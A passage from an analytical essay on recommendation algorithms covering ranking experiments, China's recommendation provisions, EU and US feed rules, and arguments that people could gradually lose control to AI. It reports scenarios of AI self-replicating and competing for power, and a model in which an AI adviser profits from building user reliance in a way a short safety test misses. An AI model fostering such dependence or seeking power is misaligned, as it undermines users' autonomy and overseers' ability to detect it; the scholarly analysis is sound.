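Here d is the direct effect of her own feed on her opinions, and s is the indirect effect of ranking through what everybody posts. An experiment switches one person's feed, so this indirect effect is the same for the treatment and control groups. With invented values of 0.02 for d and 0.20 for s, the experiment would find an effect of 0.02, although abolishing ranking for everyone would change opinions by 0.22. But s could also be zero, or negative if ranking encouraged people to write better posts.

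None of the experiments measured s. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in how much their participants posted. However, the extension changed only what participants saw, not how many people saw their posts, so participants had no new reward for posting differently. Liu and colleagues note that their study, like nearly all research on YouTube, kept the supply of videos fixed.

A platform could test how ranking affects what people write by showing the calm posts of randomly chosen users to more people, or their hostile posts to fewer, and recording how their writing changes over a year. To learn how those changes in writing affect readers, it would have to change the ranking for whole communities, such as all users in randomly chosen cities, and compare them with communities where the ranking stays the same. Even this test would miss part of the effect, because national newspapers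 and politicians write for all the cities together.

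## China's right to switch recommendations off, and rules elsewhere

A law can change feeds for every user and publisher at once, which none of these experiments could do. China's provisions on algorithmic recommendation, in force since 1 March 2022, give users the right to switch off personalisation. They also require platforms to promote content the state favours, so they limit companies' influence over users but not the state's.

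### What the provisions require

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the provisions together with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. These are the articles that bear most on influence, based on the translation in DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022):

| Article | What a platform must do |
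|---|---|
| 6 | Uphold "mainstream value orientations" and spread "positive energy" |
| 8 | Check its algorithms and their results regularly, and build none that lead users into addiction or excessive spending |
| 10 | Keep illegal or harmful keywords out of users' interest profiles |
| 11 | Allow for manual intervention and user choice, and show content with mainstream values on front pages, in trending searches and in pop-ups |
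| 12 | (Encouraged only) Remove duplicates, spread similar items apart and make ranking rules clearer |
| 14 | Not use algorithms to manipulate rankings, influence public opinion or evade supervision |
| 16 | Tell users about its recommendations and publish their basic principles, purposes and workings |
| 17 | Offer a feed that does not target personal characteristics, or a convenient off switch, and let users choose or delete the tags that describe them |
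| 18 | Not lead minors into online addiction |
| 24 | Register any algorithm that can sway public opinion or mobilise people, within ten working days of starting the service |

Article 17 lets a platform keep ranking items for people who opt out, as long as it stops using their personal characteristics. It can comply by showing everybody whatever is popular. When Alibaba did roughly that for a day in 2019, the homepage showed only a small fraction of its usual range of products, so opting out can end the targeting without making a feed more varied.

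Article 8 comes closest to Russell's concern, but it doesn't define addiction or specify how to measure it. It bans "setting up" models that lead people into addiction, but a system trained to bring users back might learn to addict them without anybody intending it. The duty to check results at least gives companies a reason to look for such cases. The provisions have no rule on changing people's tastes in general. They don't mention information cocoons, and Article 12, the article most relevant to cocoons, is voluntary.

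The fines are small. Where no other law applies, a company that breaks Article 8 or 17 gets a warning and a deadline to comply. If it refuses or the case is serious, the fine is between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000). The authorities can also suspend updates to the service, which would cost a company like Douyin far more than the fine.

### How the rules began

The rules grew out of a dispute over Toutiao, a news app from Douyin's parent company ByteDance that had become the most popular in China by 2016. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, recounts a December 2016 interview in which ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, said the algorithm's only goal was to match people with content that interested them. He rejected the idea that the company should teach users values or needed an editor-in-chief. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper,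 soon replied that an era of algorithms needed editors-in-chief even more.

In September 2017 the newspaper's website published articles attacking recommendation algorithms three days in a row. The second article said the algorithms trapped readers in information cocoons. That December, officials in Beijing summoned Toutiao's managers. Two days later the app replaced its channel for social news with one that promoted the Party's account of events, and made the new channel the default. In April 2018 the CAC ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks. The broadcasting regulator permanently banned another ByteDance app, which people used to share jokes, and Zhang apologised.

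Sheehan thinks the main motive was control over which stories people see, which the Party had largely decided since 1949. Even when private media and websites challenged its power, the Party could hold a person responsible for featuring a story. Toutiao, however, let an algorithm choose the stories. Sheehan doesn't dismiss the other complaints about these apps. An employee of a different news app told him that whenever its number of monthly users began to fall, the team put more sexual content into people's feeds, and the number recovered.

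Rules from December 2019 required platforms to use personalisation to present "positive" content. The user rights, including the right to switch recommendations off, seem to have come later, as academics, journalists and companies joined the debate.

### Who may steer the feed

Article 14 bars platforms from using algorithms to influence public opinion, but Article 11 requires them to display content reflecting mainstream values most prominently. No article limits what officials may ask a platform to promote or hide. Users can turn off personalisation, but they can't turn off the content that Article 11 requires on the front page.

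Douyin's rules for trending events, which it issued in May 2025 after consulting regulators, experts and the media, suggest how this works in practice. The Douyin employee in Huxiu's interview says that staff give wider distribution to posts in which authoritative media convey facts and rational views. The company also limits rumours, extreme opinions and accounts that exploit the news for traffic. He adds that hostile comments are a tiny share of what users write and that their share of what users see is almost ten times smaller, but he gives no underlying figures. If he is right, Douyin can make one kind of speech nearly disappear from view. Few people would object to hiding abuse, but a platform could use the same tools on any other kind of speech.

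The regulator is open about the political purpose. Zhuang Rongwen (2026), who heads the CAC, writes about governing the whole internet in *以网络生态治理更好服务国家造福人民*, an article in the Party journal *Qiushi*. He repeats Xi Jinping's warning that the Party cannot pass the test of long-term rule unless it passes the test of the internet, and he calls for mainstream opinion to lead online. This governance determines what people are shown, but that doesn't establish that the promoted material changes what they believe.

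### From the 2024 campaign to the drafts of 2026

In November 2024 the CAC and the three other agencies began a campaign against the misuse of algorithms. Its targets included information cocoons, manipulated trending lists, price discrimination and the treatment of delivery workers. Dou reported in 2025 that Douyin, Xiaohongshu and other platforms had adjusted their algorithms.

Douyin's March 2025 disclosure, which included its scoring formula, came soon after the campaign. ByteDance had made a similar attempt in January 2018, when Toutiao's senior algorithm architect publicly explained how the app worked. The block on downloads followed three months later. Such disclosures have limited value for outsiders. Article 16 requires only basic principles, so a platform can comply without publishing its weights, and changing the weights alone can reverse a ranking.

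In February 2026 the CAC called in representatives of 19 large platforms that offer everyday services and told them to fix the problems on a "negative list" of algorithm uses, according to MLex's *China tightens algorithm oversight of lifestyle platforms with new push* (2026). The aim was to protect gig workers and the wider public.

In July the CAC published a new draft of its general rules for internet services. According to Yicai's summary, it would forbid companies to force "intelligent" services, including recommendation algorithms, on users. It would also ban using algorithms to disrupt public opinion or evade supervision. The draft itself requires companies and their regulators to uphold the leadership of the Communist Party. In December Zhuang still listed this revision as work to be done.

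A separate draft regulation on minors followed in September. It has 25 articles and covers age checks, content review, algorithm management and a special mode for minors, according to China Daily's *Draft regulation aims to shield minors online* (2026). It would also stop people under 16 from hosting livestreams. The comment period ended on 17 October.

The 2022 provisions remain the main rules on recommendations for adults. The lawyers Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) list the off switch among companies' current duties in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, their survey of China's AI rules. More than four years after the provisions took effect, Zhuang still names information cocoons and induced addiction as problems that accompany algorithms. But without an agreed measure of either problem, it is hard to tell whether the rules have reduced it.

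### Finding and using the off switch

The off switch can help only people who know about it and want to use it. *Algorithmic Recommendations Can Finally Be Turned Off* is CSIS's translation of a Chinese commentary from 2022, when the switches were new. The author, who works in IT, had some trouble finding them in several major apps, and argues that a function most people can't find might as well not exist. The author also asks whether platforms should need a user's express permission before they personalise anything.

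Platforms have since added "cocoon-breaking" tools, which let people assess or widen the range of their recommendations without switching personalisation off. Zhuang counts "one-click cocoon-breaking" among the government's achievements. Wang and Zhang (2026), two researchers at an institute for science communication, are more critical in *“破茧”功能，何以真正破除“信息茧房”*. They write, without giving figures, that platforms put these tools deep in the settings menu and almost never advertise them, so very few people use them.

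For comparison, 24% of participants in the 2023 experiment on X had used the chronological feed beforehand. They were volunteers from a survey panel, though, and X puts its two feeds side by side at the top of the app. Fewer people would presumably use a switch deep in a menu.

Low use could mean that people don't know about the switch, or that they know about it and prefer a personalised feed. Gao, Lyu and Meng (2025), in *How Different Information Nudges Influence Users to Disable Douyin’s Personalized Recommendation Algorithm*, registered a trial of whether information changes their decision. They planned to recruit 1,200 Douyin users and divide them into three equal groups:

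| Group | First message | Second message, a week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Unrelated text | Unrelated text |
| Treatment 1 | Switching off can reduce overuse | Switching off can widen your sources of information |
| Treatment 2 | Switching off can widen your sources of information | Switching off can reduce overuse |

The main outcomes are whether people switch personalisation off and how long they use Douyin. Participants upload screenshots of the settings page, so the researchers don't rely on what people say they did. Surveys also cover well-being, efficiency at work, polarisation and preferences for different video topics, and the last round takes place four weeks after the main part of the study ends.

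Only the first week can show which message works better, because after that both treatment groups have read both messages. The screenshots may also affect the result, since everyone, including the control group, has to find the switch to take one. The trial therefore tests whether reasons persuade people who already know where the switch is, and it can't show how much a more visible switch would help.

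The researchers calculate that they can reliably detect a difference of 9.9 percentage points in the share of people who switch off. This assumes that about half of them do. The smallest detectable difference between two groups of 400 is roughly

2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/400)

where p is the share who switch off. If p is only 5%, the result is about 4.3 points, so a message would have to nearly double the rate before the trial could reliably detect its effect.

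They also plan to ask why some people switch personalisation back on. These people might overvalue the next few minutes of entertainment, or might have misjudged what the impersonal feed would be like. They might also show "projection bias", the assumption that they will always want what they want now. The answers would help show whether turning it back on is a considered choice or a lapse. The registry entry, from May 2025, lists the trial as still in development and has no results.

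The first message is based on the team's Douyin research, which found that people used the app less after four weeks without personalisation. The second message is harder to defend as a general claim. Spotify users without personalised recommendations heard a wider range of podcasts, but Taobao's non-personalised homepage was full of furniture and groceries.

### The dispute over information cocoons

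The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term "information cocoon" in the 2000s to describe what happens when people choose only information that pleases them and so stop encountering other views. In his account the narrowing begins with people's own choices, whereas *People's Daily* blamed the algorithm.

Qu and Xu (2026) tried to combine the two explanations in *解构“信息茧房”*, a statistical study of Chinese users. They found that information cocoons were deeper among users who saw the algorithm as highly personalised and had stronger cognitive biases. Cocoons were weaker among users who saw the algorithm as transparent, partly because these users searched for information more actively. But the study measured users' perceptions of the algorithm, not how it worked. People may well describe a feed as personalised and opaque because they feel trapped by it.

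In *Algorithms are not the culprit behind a polarised public*, Zhang Yuze, a lecturer in Beijing, rejects most of the case against algorithms. He cites a Reuters Institute review that found real echo chambers are rare, and a British estimate that only 6–8% of people live in partisan ones. People who get news through search engines and social media tend to come across more sources. He adds that platforms want users to stay for years and that a repetitive feed drives them away. His source for this is Douyin's own account of its principles, which is weak evidence of how the system behaves.

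He also doubts that breaking a cocoon would help. In an experiment by Christopher Bail and colleagues, Americans who spent a month following a Twitter account with messages from the other political side became more extreme, although the change was statistically significant only among Republicans. In a simulation at the University of Amsterdam, AI agents could only post, repost and follow one another. Even without an elaborate recommender, partisan clusters formed and extreme agents gained the most influence. Showing the agents more posts from the other side had almost no effect. A chronological feed spread attention more evenly but increased the relative influence of extreme agents. The agents may have imitated habits that people picked up on platforms with recommenders, so the simulation is weaker evidence than the experiment with real people.

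Zhang is right that algorithms did not start polarisation, which was rising in the United States long before ranked feeds existed. But he overstates his case if he means that they have little political effect. X's algorithm changed people's views on policy in seven weeks, though not their feelings about the parties. Moving hostile posts down the feed made people slightly warmer towards the other side.

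Most of his evidence also concerns partisan news in Western countries. The Chinese complaint is broader, because someone can be in a cocoon of games and celebrity gossip without being polarised about anything. As proof that algorithms can uncover interests people didn't know they had, Zhang points to a 450-minute video about the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber* that drew 300 million views. The video shows that a demanding subject can reach a huge audience. But a wider range of content isn't always more accurate. Huxiu's introduction to the Douyin interview lists rumours that Douyin's algorithm has spread, including a claim that the same novel secretly mourns the Ming dynasty.

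Wang and Zhang Lijie, the critics of the cocoon-breaking tools, want regulators to require prominent buttons and independent tests of whether people can find them. They also want platforms to put leading research institutes, universities and well-known scholars on a "white list" and give their posts extra weight in the ranking. This could improve the science in people's feeds, but it would replace some of what users choose with what approved institutions think they should see, and a person with no interest in science might gain nothing. A small bonus in the ranking can also have effects nobody planned, just as the bedtime reminders kept people up later.

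### Europe and the United States

The European Union's Digital Services Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling. Where a platform offers several versions, people must be able to switch between them in the part of the app where the ranking appears, which rules out the buried menus that Chinese critics complain about. Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Unlike China's rules, the act does not require platforms to promote mainstream values, but it does require the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to public debate, health and minors.

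The European Commission has used these risk rules against addictive design. It opened proceedings against TikTok in February 2024 and against Facebook and Instagram that May. In February 2026 it reached a preliminary view that TikTok had broken the law with features such as endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and its highly personalised recommender. This approach targets the design itself, so it doesn't depend on users finding a setting that turns recommendations off.

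In the United States, the main laws on feeds come from the states and cover minors. In 2024, New York and California passed laws that restrict feeds based on a minor's data unless a parent consents. Such feeds are therefore off by default for minors, much as the 2022 Chinese commentary proposed for everyone. A trade group for technology companies challenged California's law as a violation of free speech, but in September 2025 a federal appeals court declined to block most of it.

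American courts have also had to decide who is responsible for what an algorithm recommends. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled in a case about a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a dangerous "challenge" after TikTok recommended videos of it. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own expression, so the usual legal immunity for what users post did not cover them.

### When a request conflicts with later clicks

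Many newer controls let people adjust a personalised feed instead of leaving it. Threads, Meta's text-based app, introduced "Your Algo" on 16 June 2026, and Instagram and TikTok have similar tools, according to *Social media's next evolution* (2026). In October, Facebook began letting people adjust their feeds through written requests. These controls also suit the companies, because people engage more with a feed that matches their interests more closely.

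How long a request lasts depends on how much weight the recommender gives it against later clicks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman asks for half of her feed to be about science, and the system gives this request as much weight as 50 of her viewing choices. Only 10% of the videos she then chooses to watch are about science. After n choices, the system's estimate of the share she wants is

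share = (50 × 0.5 + n × 0.1) / (50 + n)

| Choices since the request | Estimated share of science |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 30% |
| 200 | 18% |
| 400 | 14% |

A typical user of a large short-video app sees about 400 videos a day, so most of the request's effect could be gone by the next morning. Wang and Zhang Lijie describe a similar pattern on Chinese platforms. They write that the feed soon narrows again unless people respond strongly and immediately to the new material.

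A platform could instead guarantee that at least a fifth of her feed is about science until she withdraws the request, and use her clicks only to choose which science videos to show. This would keep her considered choice in place when other videos tempt her, in line with Zhang Yuze's proposal that platforms reward what people value on reflection over what they click on impulsively. But it would also keep sending science videos to someone who has tried them and found she doesn't like them. The platform couldn't tell temptation from dislike by her clicks, so it would have to ask her from time to time whether she still wants science videos.

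China's provisions settle this conflict only for people who switch recommendations off entirely. The platform must then stop the recommendations immediately, whatever they click on later. Users can also delete a tag such as "celebrity gossip", but Article 17 doesn't specify whether the platform may add it back after they watch another celebrity video.

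## The argument that people could gradually lose control

Off switches and written requests help only if people notice that a feed is serving them badly and still want to correct it. Several researchers argue that this could stop being true as people hand more and more decisions to AI, even if no AI system ever tries to take power. Applied to recommenders, their reasoning runs as follows:

1. Systems that learn from data influence what people see, choose and want.
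2. Each further decision handed to such a system benefits whoever hands it over.
3. People come to depend on the systems, which makes it costly to take the decisions back.
4. People whose wants the systems have shaped are less likely to object.
5. People can therefore lose control without any system seizing it.

The works behind this argument disagree about what people would lose and how they would lose it.

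### Four versions of the argument

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies, governments and cultures serve people's interests at all. One reason is that people steer them on purpose, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, but the researchers think it matters more that institutions need people. Companies need workers, who then have wages to spend, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI did most of this work, institutions could keep running with much less reason to look after people. Some governments funded by oil already depend little on taxes from their citizens, and the researchers fear the same would be true of a state funded by taxes on AI profits. Recommenders play a small part in this account, as one of the few cases where people have already delegated economic choices to software.

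In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that competition could lead people to lose control. Companies that refused to let AI guide their decisions would fall behind those that accepted it. AI-run businesses would then set a pace that only more AI could match, and people would lose the skills they needed to take over again. They compare the result to a power grid, which nobody can shut off without causing immense losses. They call this an erosion of control, and think it would happen through many small decisions that each seemed sensible.

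In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who also co-wrote the study of user tampering, distinguishes two routes to catastrophe. A "decisive" risk is a sudden disaster, such as a superintelligent system taking over. An "accumulative" risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until a shock makes it collapse. Her example is set in 2040, after years of manipulation (partly through recommenders), surveillance, hacking and job losses. A cyberattack cuts off power on three continents, and a society that no longer trusts its institutions cannot recover.

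Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, assumes that AI will act in people's best interests, but thinks they would still lose their autonomy. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot make good ones. He argues that once AI reliably chooses better jobs, meals and partners than people do, people get worse results by choosing for themselves, and they gradually forget how to do it.

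| | What people lose | What causes the loss | Does it need a sudden shock? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kulveit and colleagues | Influence over the economy, culture and the state | Institutions stop needing people's work and thought | No |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | The practical ability to oversee AI or switch it off | Competition, then dependence | No |
| Kasirzadeh | Society's ability to recover | Many smaller harms that make one another worse | Yes |
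| Krook | The ability to run their own lives | AI decides better than they do | No |

The same evidence can therefore count against one version of the argument without affecting another. If surveys found that people were happy with what AI chose for them, that would not weaken Krook's version, because he thinks nothing can make up for lost autonomy.

### Chinese views on losing control

Zhang Bo, a Tsinghua University professor who helped to found AI research in China, thinks people have already lost some control. At an internet conference in Wuzhen in 2022, he said that people had expected to lose control of robots only when robots were about as intelligent as humans. Instead, in the translation in Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks in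 general, and meant that engineers cannot fully explain or guarantee what they do. This is also true of the networks inside recommenders, but people can still switch them off. Logogram notes that Zhang is also chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, so he has some incentive to stress the danger.

Huang Tiejun, who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, makes a distinction similar to Kasirzadeh's. He says some risks alarm everyone at once, as the first atomic bomb did, while others resemble pollution from chemical fertiliser, which does great harm but is hard to measure while it builds up.

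China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which two bodies under the internet regulator released in September 2025, describes a sudden loss of control. In its scenario, an AI system makes an unexpected leap in intelligence, gathers resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for power. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the framework is not binding but may lead to technical standards. The framework says that people should keep the final say at critical stages, and suggests circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. A stop button suits a sudden crisis, but it would be much less useful in the situation that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, where everyone can reach the button but the consequences of pressing it would be too severe. Elsewhere, the framework mentions slower harms,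 including that reliance on AI tools could erode people's ability to learn and create independently.

### Two ways for a feed to be out of control

In *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (Tsinghua Center for International Security and Strategy, 2025), the legal scholar Li Qiang writes that he found no established Chinese definition of loss of control over AI, and proposes one that covers both sudden and gradual cases. Under his definition, people lose control if an AI system does not operate in line with the objectives they intended, or if they cannot effectively oversee its operation and intervene.

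Because the two parts are joined by "or", a feed that meets only one of them still counts as out of control. When the bedtime reminders on a Chinese short-video platform kept users up, the recommender was not producing the result people intended, but the staff could change or stop the promotion at any time.

Conversely, a system can meet its owner's objective while the people it affects cannot oversee or correct it. Suppose a feed raises viewing time as its owner intends, but its users can't find the off switch and regulators can't see how it works. Li's definition refers only to "humans", so whether control has been lost here depends on which humans we consider.

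Li also suggests borrowing two tests that international law uses to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its actions. It has "effective control" over a particular act only if it directly ordered that act. By analogy, Douyin has overall control of its recommender but seldom has effective control of a single recommendation, because employees seldom order one directly. That alone is not alarming, since the head of any large organisation is in the same position. Losing overall control would be far more serious, but no platform discussed so far appears to have lost it.

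### Wants that other people already shape

Experiments leave little doubt that recommenders influence what people see and choose. The evidence that recommenders change what people want is much weaker. X's algorithm shifted some views on policy, but it may have done so only by changing what people believed. The Chinese trials that linked recommendations to impatience were small and found an effect only in men.

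Recommenders may change what people want, but so do newspapers, advertisers, teachers and friends, and few people would say that humanity lost control to newspapers. Kulveit and colleagues reply that earlier technologies only carried culture between people, whereas AI can also create, select and spread it. They add that harmful ideas used to be limited because communities that adopted ruinous ones tended to fail, and the ideas declined with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could keep an idea going without human followers.

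This reply is more convincing for a future in which AI systems make most culture and pass it among themselves than for today's feeds. A feed still needs people to watch it, and one that made its users miserable enough would lose them. But this limit is loose. The tobacco industry, which Kulveit and colleagues mention for its long campaign to influence policy and public attitudes, profited for decades from customers it was harming.

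Feeds are new in that they adjust to each person within minutes and can test many approaches at once. The comparison with friends on WeChat gives little sign that feeds are unusually persuasive, though these abilities should make them more persuasive than newspapers.

### From weeks to decades

Most of the experiments lasted between a day and eight weeks, while the argument is about decades. Small effects might build up, or people might get used to the system and stop responding to it.

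Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models how reliance on an AI adviser could build up. His everyday example is a driver who starts to use an app for directions. The app is usually right, so she stops checking it, and a year later she can't find the way on her own. Her goals are the same as before, but she has lost the habit of overruling the app. If ε is the share of her behaviour that follows the advice, then

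next ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)

Here η is how strongly the advice builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. The next table uses invented weekly values for two people. Both start with no reliance and have an η of 0.02, but δ is 0.01 for one and 0.10 for the other.

| | After 7 weeks of use | 4 weeks later, if use stops at week 7 | After a year of use | Eventual level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
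| Reliance fades slowly | 13% | 12% | 53% | 67% |
| Reliance fades quickly | 10% | 6% | 17% | 17% |

These two people would look almost the same in a seven-week experiment, although one ends up four times as reliant as the other. A follow-up after they stop would show the difference much more clearly. The bedtime-reminder study included such a follow-up, and the effect on late-night viewing lasted longer than the effect on total viewing.

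An adviser's incentives also depend on the length of the session. In Oberman's worked example, the adviser's reward is the user's approval in each round. Building up the user's reliance increases the adviser's total reward in a session of 16 rounds, but not in one of 15, so a safety test that stopped at 15 would not detect the problem. Oberman shows that resetting the adviser's memory often enough removes the incentive, though it does not undo the effects the adviser has already had.

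He calls his equation a caricature and leaves changes in what people want to future work. So the model shows only that a weak effect after a few weeks could be followed by a strong effect later or by almost no further effect. It doesn't show that decades of recommendations will change what anyone wants.

### Who gains from each handover

The claim that every handover benefits whoever makes it rests mainly on competition. Suppose that two news apps can each rely on editors or on an algorithm, and that profits, in invented units, are as follows:

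| | Rival uses editors | Rival uses an algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| This app uses editors | 10 | 4 |
| This app uses an algorithm | 14 | 8 |

Each app earns more with an algorithm, whatever its rival does, so both switch and each earns 8 instead of 10. Neither can do better by switching back alone. A law that bound both could return each to 10, which is why much of the argument depends on whether governments stay able and willing to act.

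Companies also take decisions back. Douyin has human reviewers choose among the videos for its minors' mode, and Facebook's staff cut the weight of reshares by hand when viral posts turned out to be harmful. The gains from automation can also be smaller than they look, since Alibaba's customers made up for about half of their lost homepage spending by searching. Companies therefore have an incentive to hand over decisions, but not one strong enough to make them hand over every decision.

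### Whether companies hold the control

Companies decide what their recommenders optimize for. They set the weights, choose whether to prioritize clicks or retention, and can replace the whole system, as X did. On this view, power has moved from users to owners, and describing this as losing control to "systems" understates the owners' responsibility.

Jedlička (2026) makes a similar point about AI in general in *Why do we need social singularity?*. A few corporations control the leading research, and he thinks their owners' choices will shape the technology for a long time. His example is Elon Musk's company xAI, which presented its chatbot Grok as "anti-woke".

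Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a few people, but they doubt those people would keep it. AI systems might do so much work, so quickly, that nobody could follow it closely enough to stay in charge.

Recommenders have not reached that point, although companies often fail to foresee what their changes will do. Facebook was still able to cut the heavy weight it had given to reshares, though it took two years to do so.

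The remedy for a feed that users dislike depends on whether the company still controls its software. A fine or a court order can change what the system does if the company is in control, but punishing a company that has lost control may achieve very little. What is known about today's feeds suggests that companies do control them, so ordinary regulation should still work.

A government can also hold this control. Kulveit and colleagues warn that asking the state to protect culture from AI gives the state more power over how citizens understand the world. China's recommendation rules, which require official content, are an example.

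### What it costs to switch off

Recommenders are easier to do without than a power grid, so the comparison between them is weak. Hospitals and water pumps need electricity, but a feed can show the newest posts or the most popular products instead of personalised ones. People with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram used the apps less but otherwise carried on as usual. When personalisation failed on Douyin in August 2026, users were annoyed and confused, but nothing essential stopped.

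People who make a living from the feed have much more to lose. During Alibaba's one-day test, smaller sellers lost most of their homepage sales. Sellers like these have good reason to defend the recommender, however it affects shoppers. Jedlička suggests that workers and businesses that depend on AI could form a political bloc with the companies that own it, while people who lose jobs or independence might organise against AI if nobody addresses their losses. Dependence could therefore make a system hard to remove long before losing it would do much harm to society as a whole.

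Losing skills could also make it harder for people to do without recommendations. But Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who's in Charge?* that losing a skill does not always mean losing control. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars can still go where she wants with satellite navigation. The loss matters when people need the skill to judge the system or do without it. Searching is such a skill, because shoppers fall back on it when recommendations get worse. On Taobao, experienced customers coped better without personalisation than new customers did. If people who grew up with recommendations never learned to search well, doing without them would become harder with each generation, but a one-day test cannot show whether that is happening.

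### Whether people would stop objecting

The argument is more than a complaint about dependence because it holds that people with altered wants object less. That premise is the hardest to test. The most relevant data come from chatbots. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude, for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

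In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average. People may therefore like an assistant more when it weakens their judgement, though some may simply want to be told what to do. Some users later regretted sending personal messages that Claude had drafted, and wrote things like "it wasn't me".

The evidence on feeds is mixed. People who logged out of Douyin for four weeks in 2022 came to think worse of the app, as one would expect if a personalised feed keeps its users' opinion of it high. But they may just have disliked the duller feed that replaced it. In the American experiment on digital addiction, most people offered a tool to limit their own use took it up, even though they were still using the apps. And many people who complain about information cocoons on Douyin use it themselves.

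People can want something and object to wanting it. Krook draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished ordinary desires from "second-order" desires about what to want. A smoker who wishes he didn't crave cigarettes has both. If a feed made someone crave short videos, she could still object to the craving unless the feed also changed her view of it. None of the feed experiments shows a change in how people view their own cravings.

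The argument doesn't need this premise if people lose the ability to object rather than the wish to. In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), the process starts when systems selectively amplify outrage, which makes public debate look inefficient. Institutions then delegate more to AI, people get out of practice at governing themselves, and eventually they can no longer challenge the AI's decisions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that objections may also stop working. A government that needs neither its citizens' taxes nor their military service can ignore them, and AI could help its security forces stop protests before they start. But these claims concern much more capable AI in much more powerful positions, so evidence about video feeds can do little to confirm them.

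Jedlička's main criticism is that Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh count only the feedback that makes matters worse and leave out people who notice what is happening and organise against it. He points to the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the rural machine-breaking of the Swing Riots in the 1830s, and to the American screenwriters who demanded rules on AI in 2023. He admits that machine-breaking often had only a short-lived direct effect, so these cases are stronger evidence that people resist than that their resistance succeeds.

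Resistance to recommenders has changed the law in China, the European Union and some American states. These laws are good evidence against the idea that users have become too contented to complain. It is less clear how much the laws have changed what people see. Jedlička also expects countries to keep regulating AI differently, which would make a worldwide loss of control less likely. If one country regulates its feeds more strictly, people elsewhere can see what they might gain from similar rules.

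### What makes influence legitimate

A good teacher changes what students want, and people don't normally call that a loss of control. The argument is therefore incomplete without a way to distinguish acceptable influence from influence that causes people to lose control.

Sharma and colleagues consider people disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. They imagine someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might mislead her into thinking that the land is scrub, press her into putting the economy before nature, or write a public comment for her that doesn't reflect her views. A feed could also mislead her by showing her false posts, and perhaps lead her to put the economy first by showing her only one side for months.

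This test works well for false beliefs but is harder to apply to values, because somebody has to say which values are a person's own. Sharma and colleagues use "values" to mean lasting principles that guide a person across many situations and that each person has to discover for herself. This definition is little help for someone whose principles formed while she was using the feed. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that culture produces much of what people value, and that the modern Western ideal of individual freedom would have seemed wrong or incomprehensible to many earlier societies.

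Oberman looks instead at the relationship between a person and her adviser, and measures her power by what she can secure for herself whatever the adviser says. The idea comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if somebody could interfere with them at will, even if nobody ever does. By this standard, a feed that always served a user well could still be a threat if she could not overrule it. The standard avoids the question of what her true values are, but it seems too strict, because relying on a good doctor would also count as a loss of power. Sharma and colleagues, by contrast, see nothing wrong with deference in itself.

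For recommenders, it may be more useful to check how the influence works: whether it depends on false information, whether it weakens when people learn about it, and whether they can refuse it without giving up much else. The predicted ratings in the sitcom experiment fail the first two checks, because they were false and had much less effect on people who had a reason to doubt the recommender. The official content that Chinese platforms must put on their front pages fails the third, even if it is true or valuable, because users can't turn it off. A truthful, labelled advertisement that people can skip passes all three.

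Outsiders can carry out these checks without knowing what a person would really want. But a casino app would pass them if its users knew the odds and could delete it at any time. Someone who thinks such an app wrongs its users would have to argue separately that it exploits their weaknesses.

### What would count against the argument

The argument could become impossible to refute. If complaints count as evidence that recommenders do harm, and contentment counts as evidence that they have already shaped people's wants, then every possible survey result supports it. Even a long calm period would also not refute Kasirzadeh's version, because she leaves the question of how much accumulated harm would be critical to later work.

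*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a clearer standard. Permanent disempowerment requires people to lose meaningful influence and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. Dependence, temporary delegation or a limited interruption of control is not enough. By that standard, recommenders are far from causing permanent disempowerment, because companies and legislatures can still change them. The standard also exposes a gap in the argument. People will take decisions back less often if doing so is difficult and they are less inclined to object, but it doesn't follow that they can't take them back at all.

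Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how much popular content people make, how many major corporate decisions AI makes, and how much money AI spends without supervision. These figures would measure delegation rather than loss of control, since a manager who delegates a decision can still overrule it. A more informative measure would be how often people try to overrule a system, and whether it then does what they asked.

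The individual premises are easier to test. Each of these findings would count against one of them:

| Premise | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Recommenders change what people want | After years on randomly assigned feeds, people choose alike from the same menu, given the same facts |
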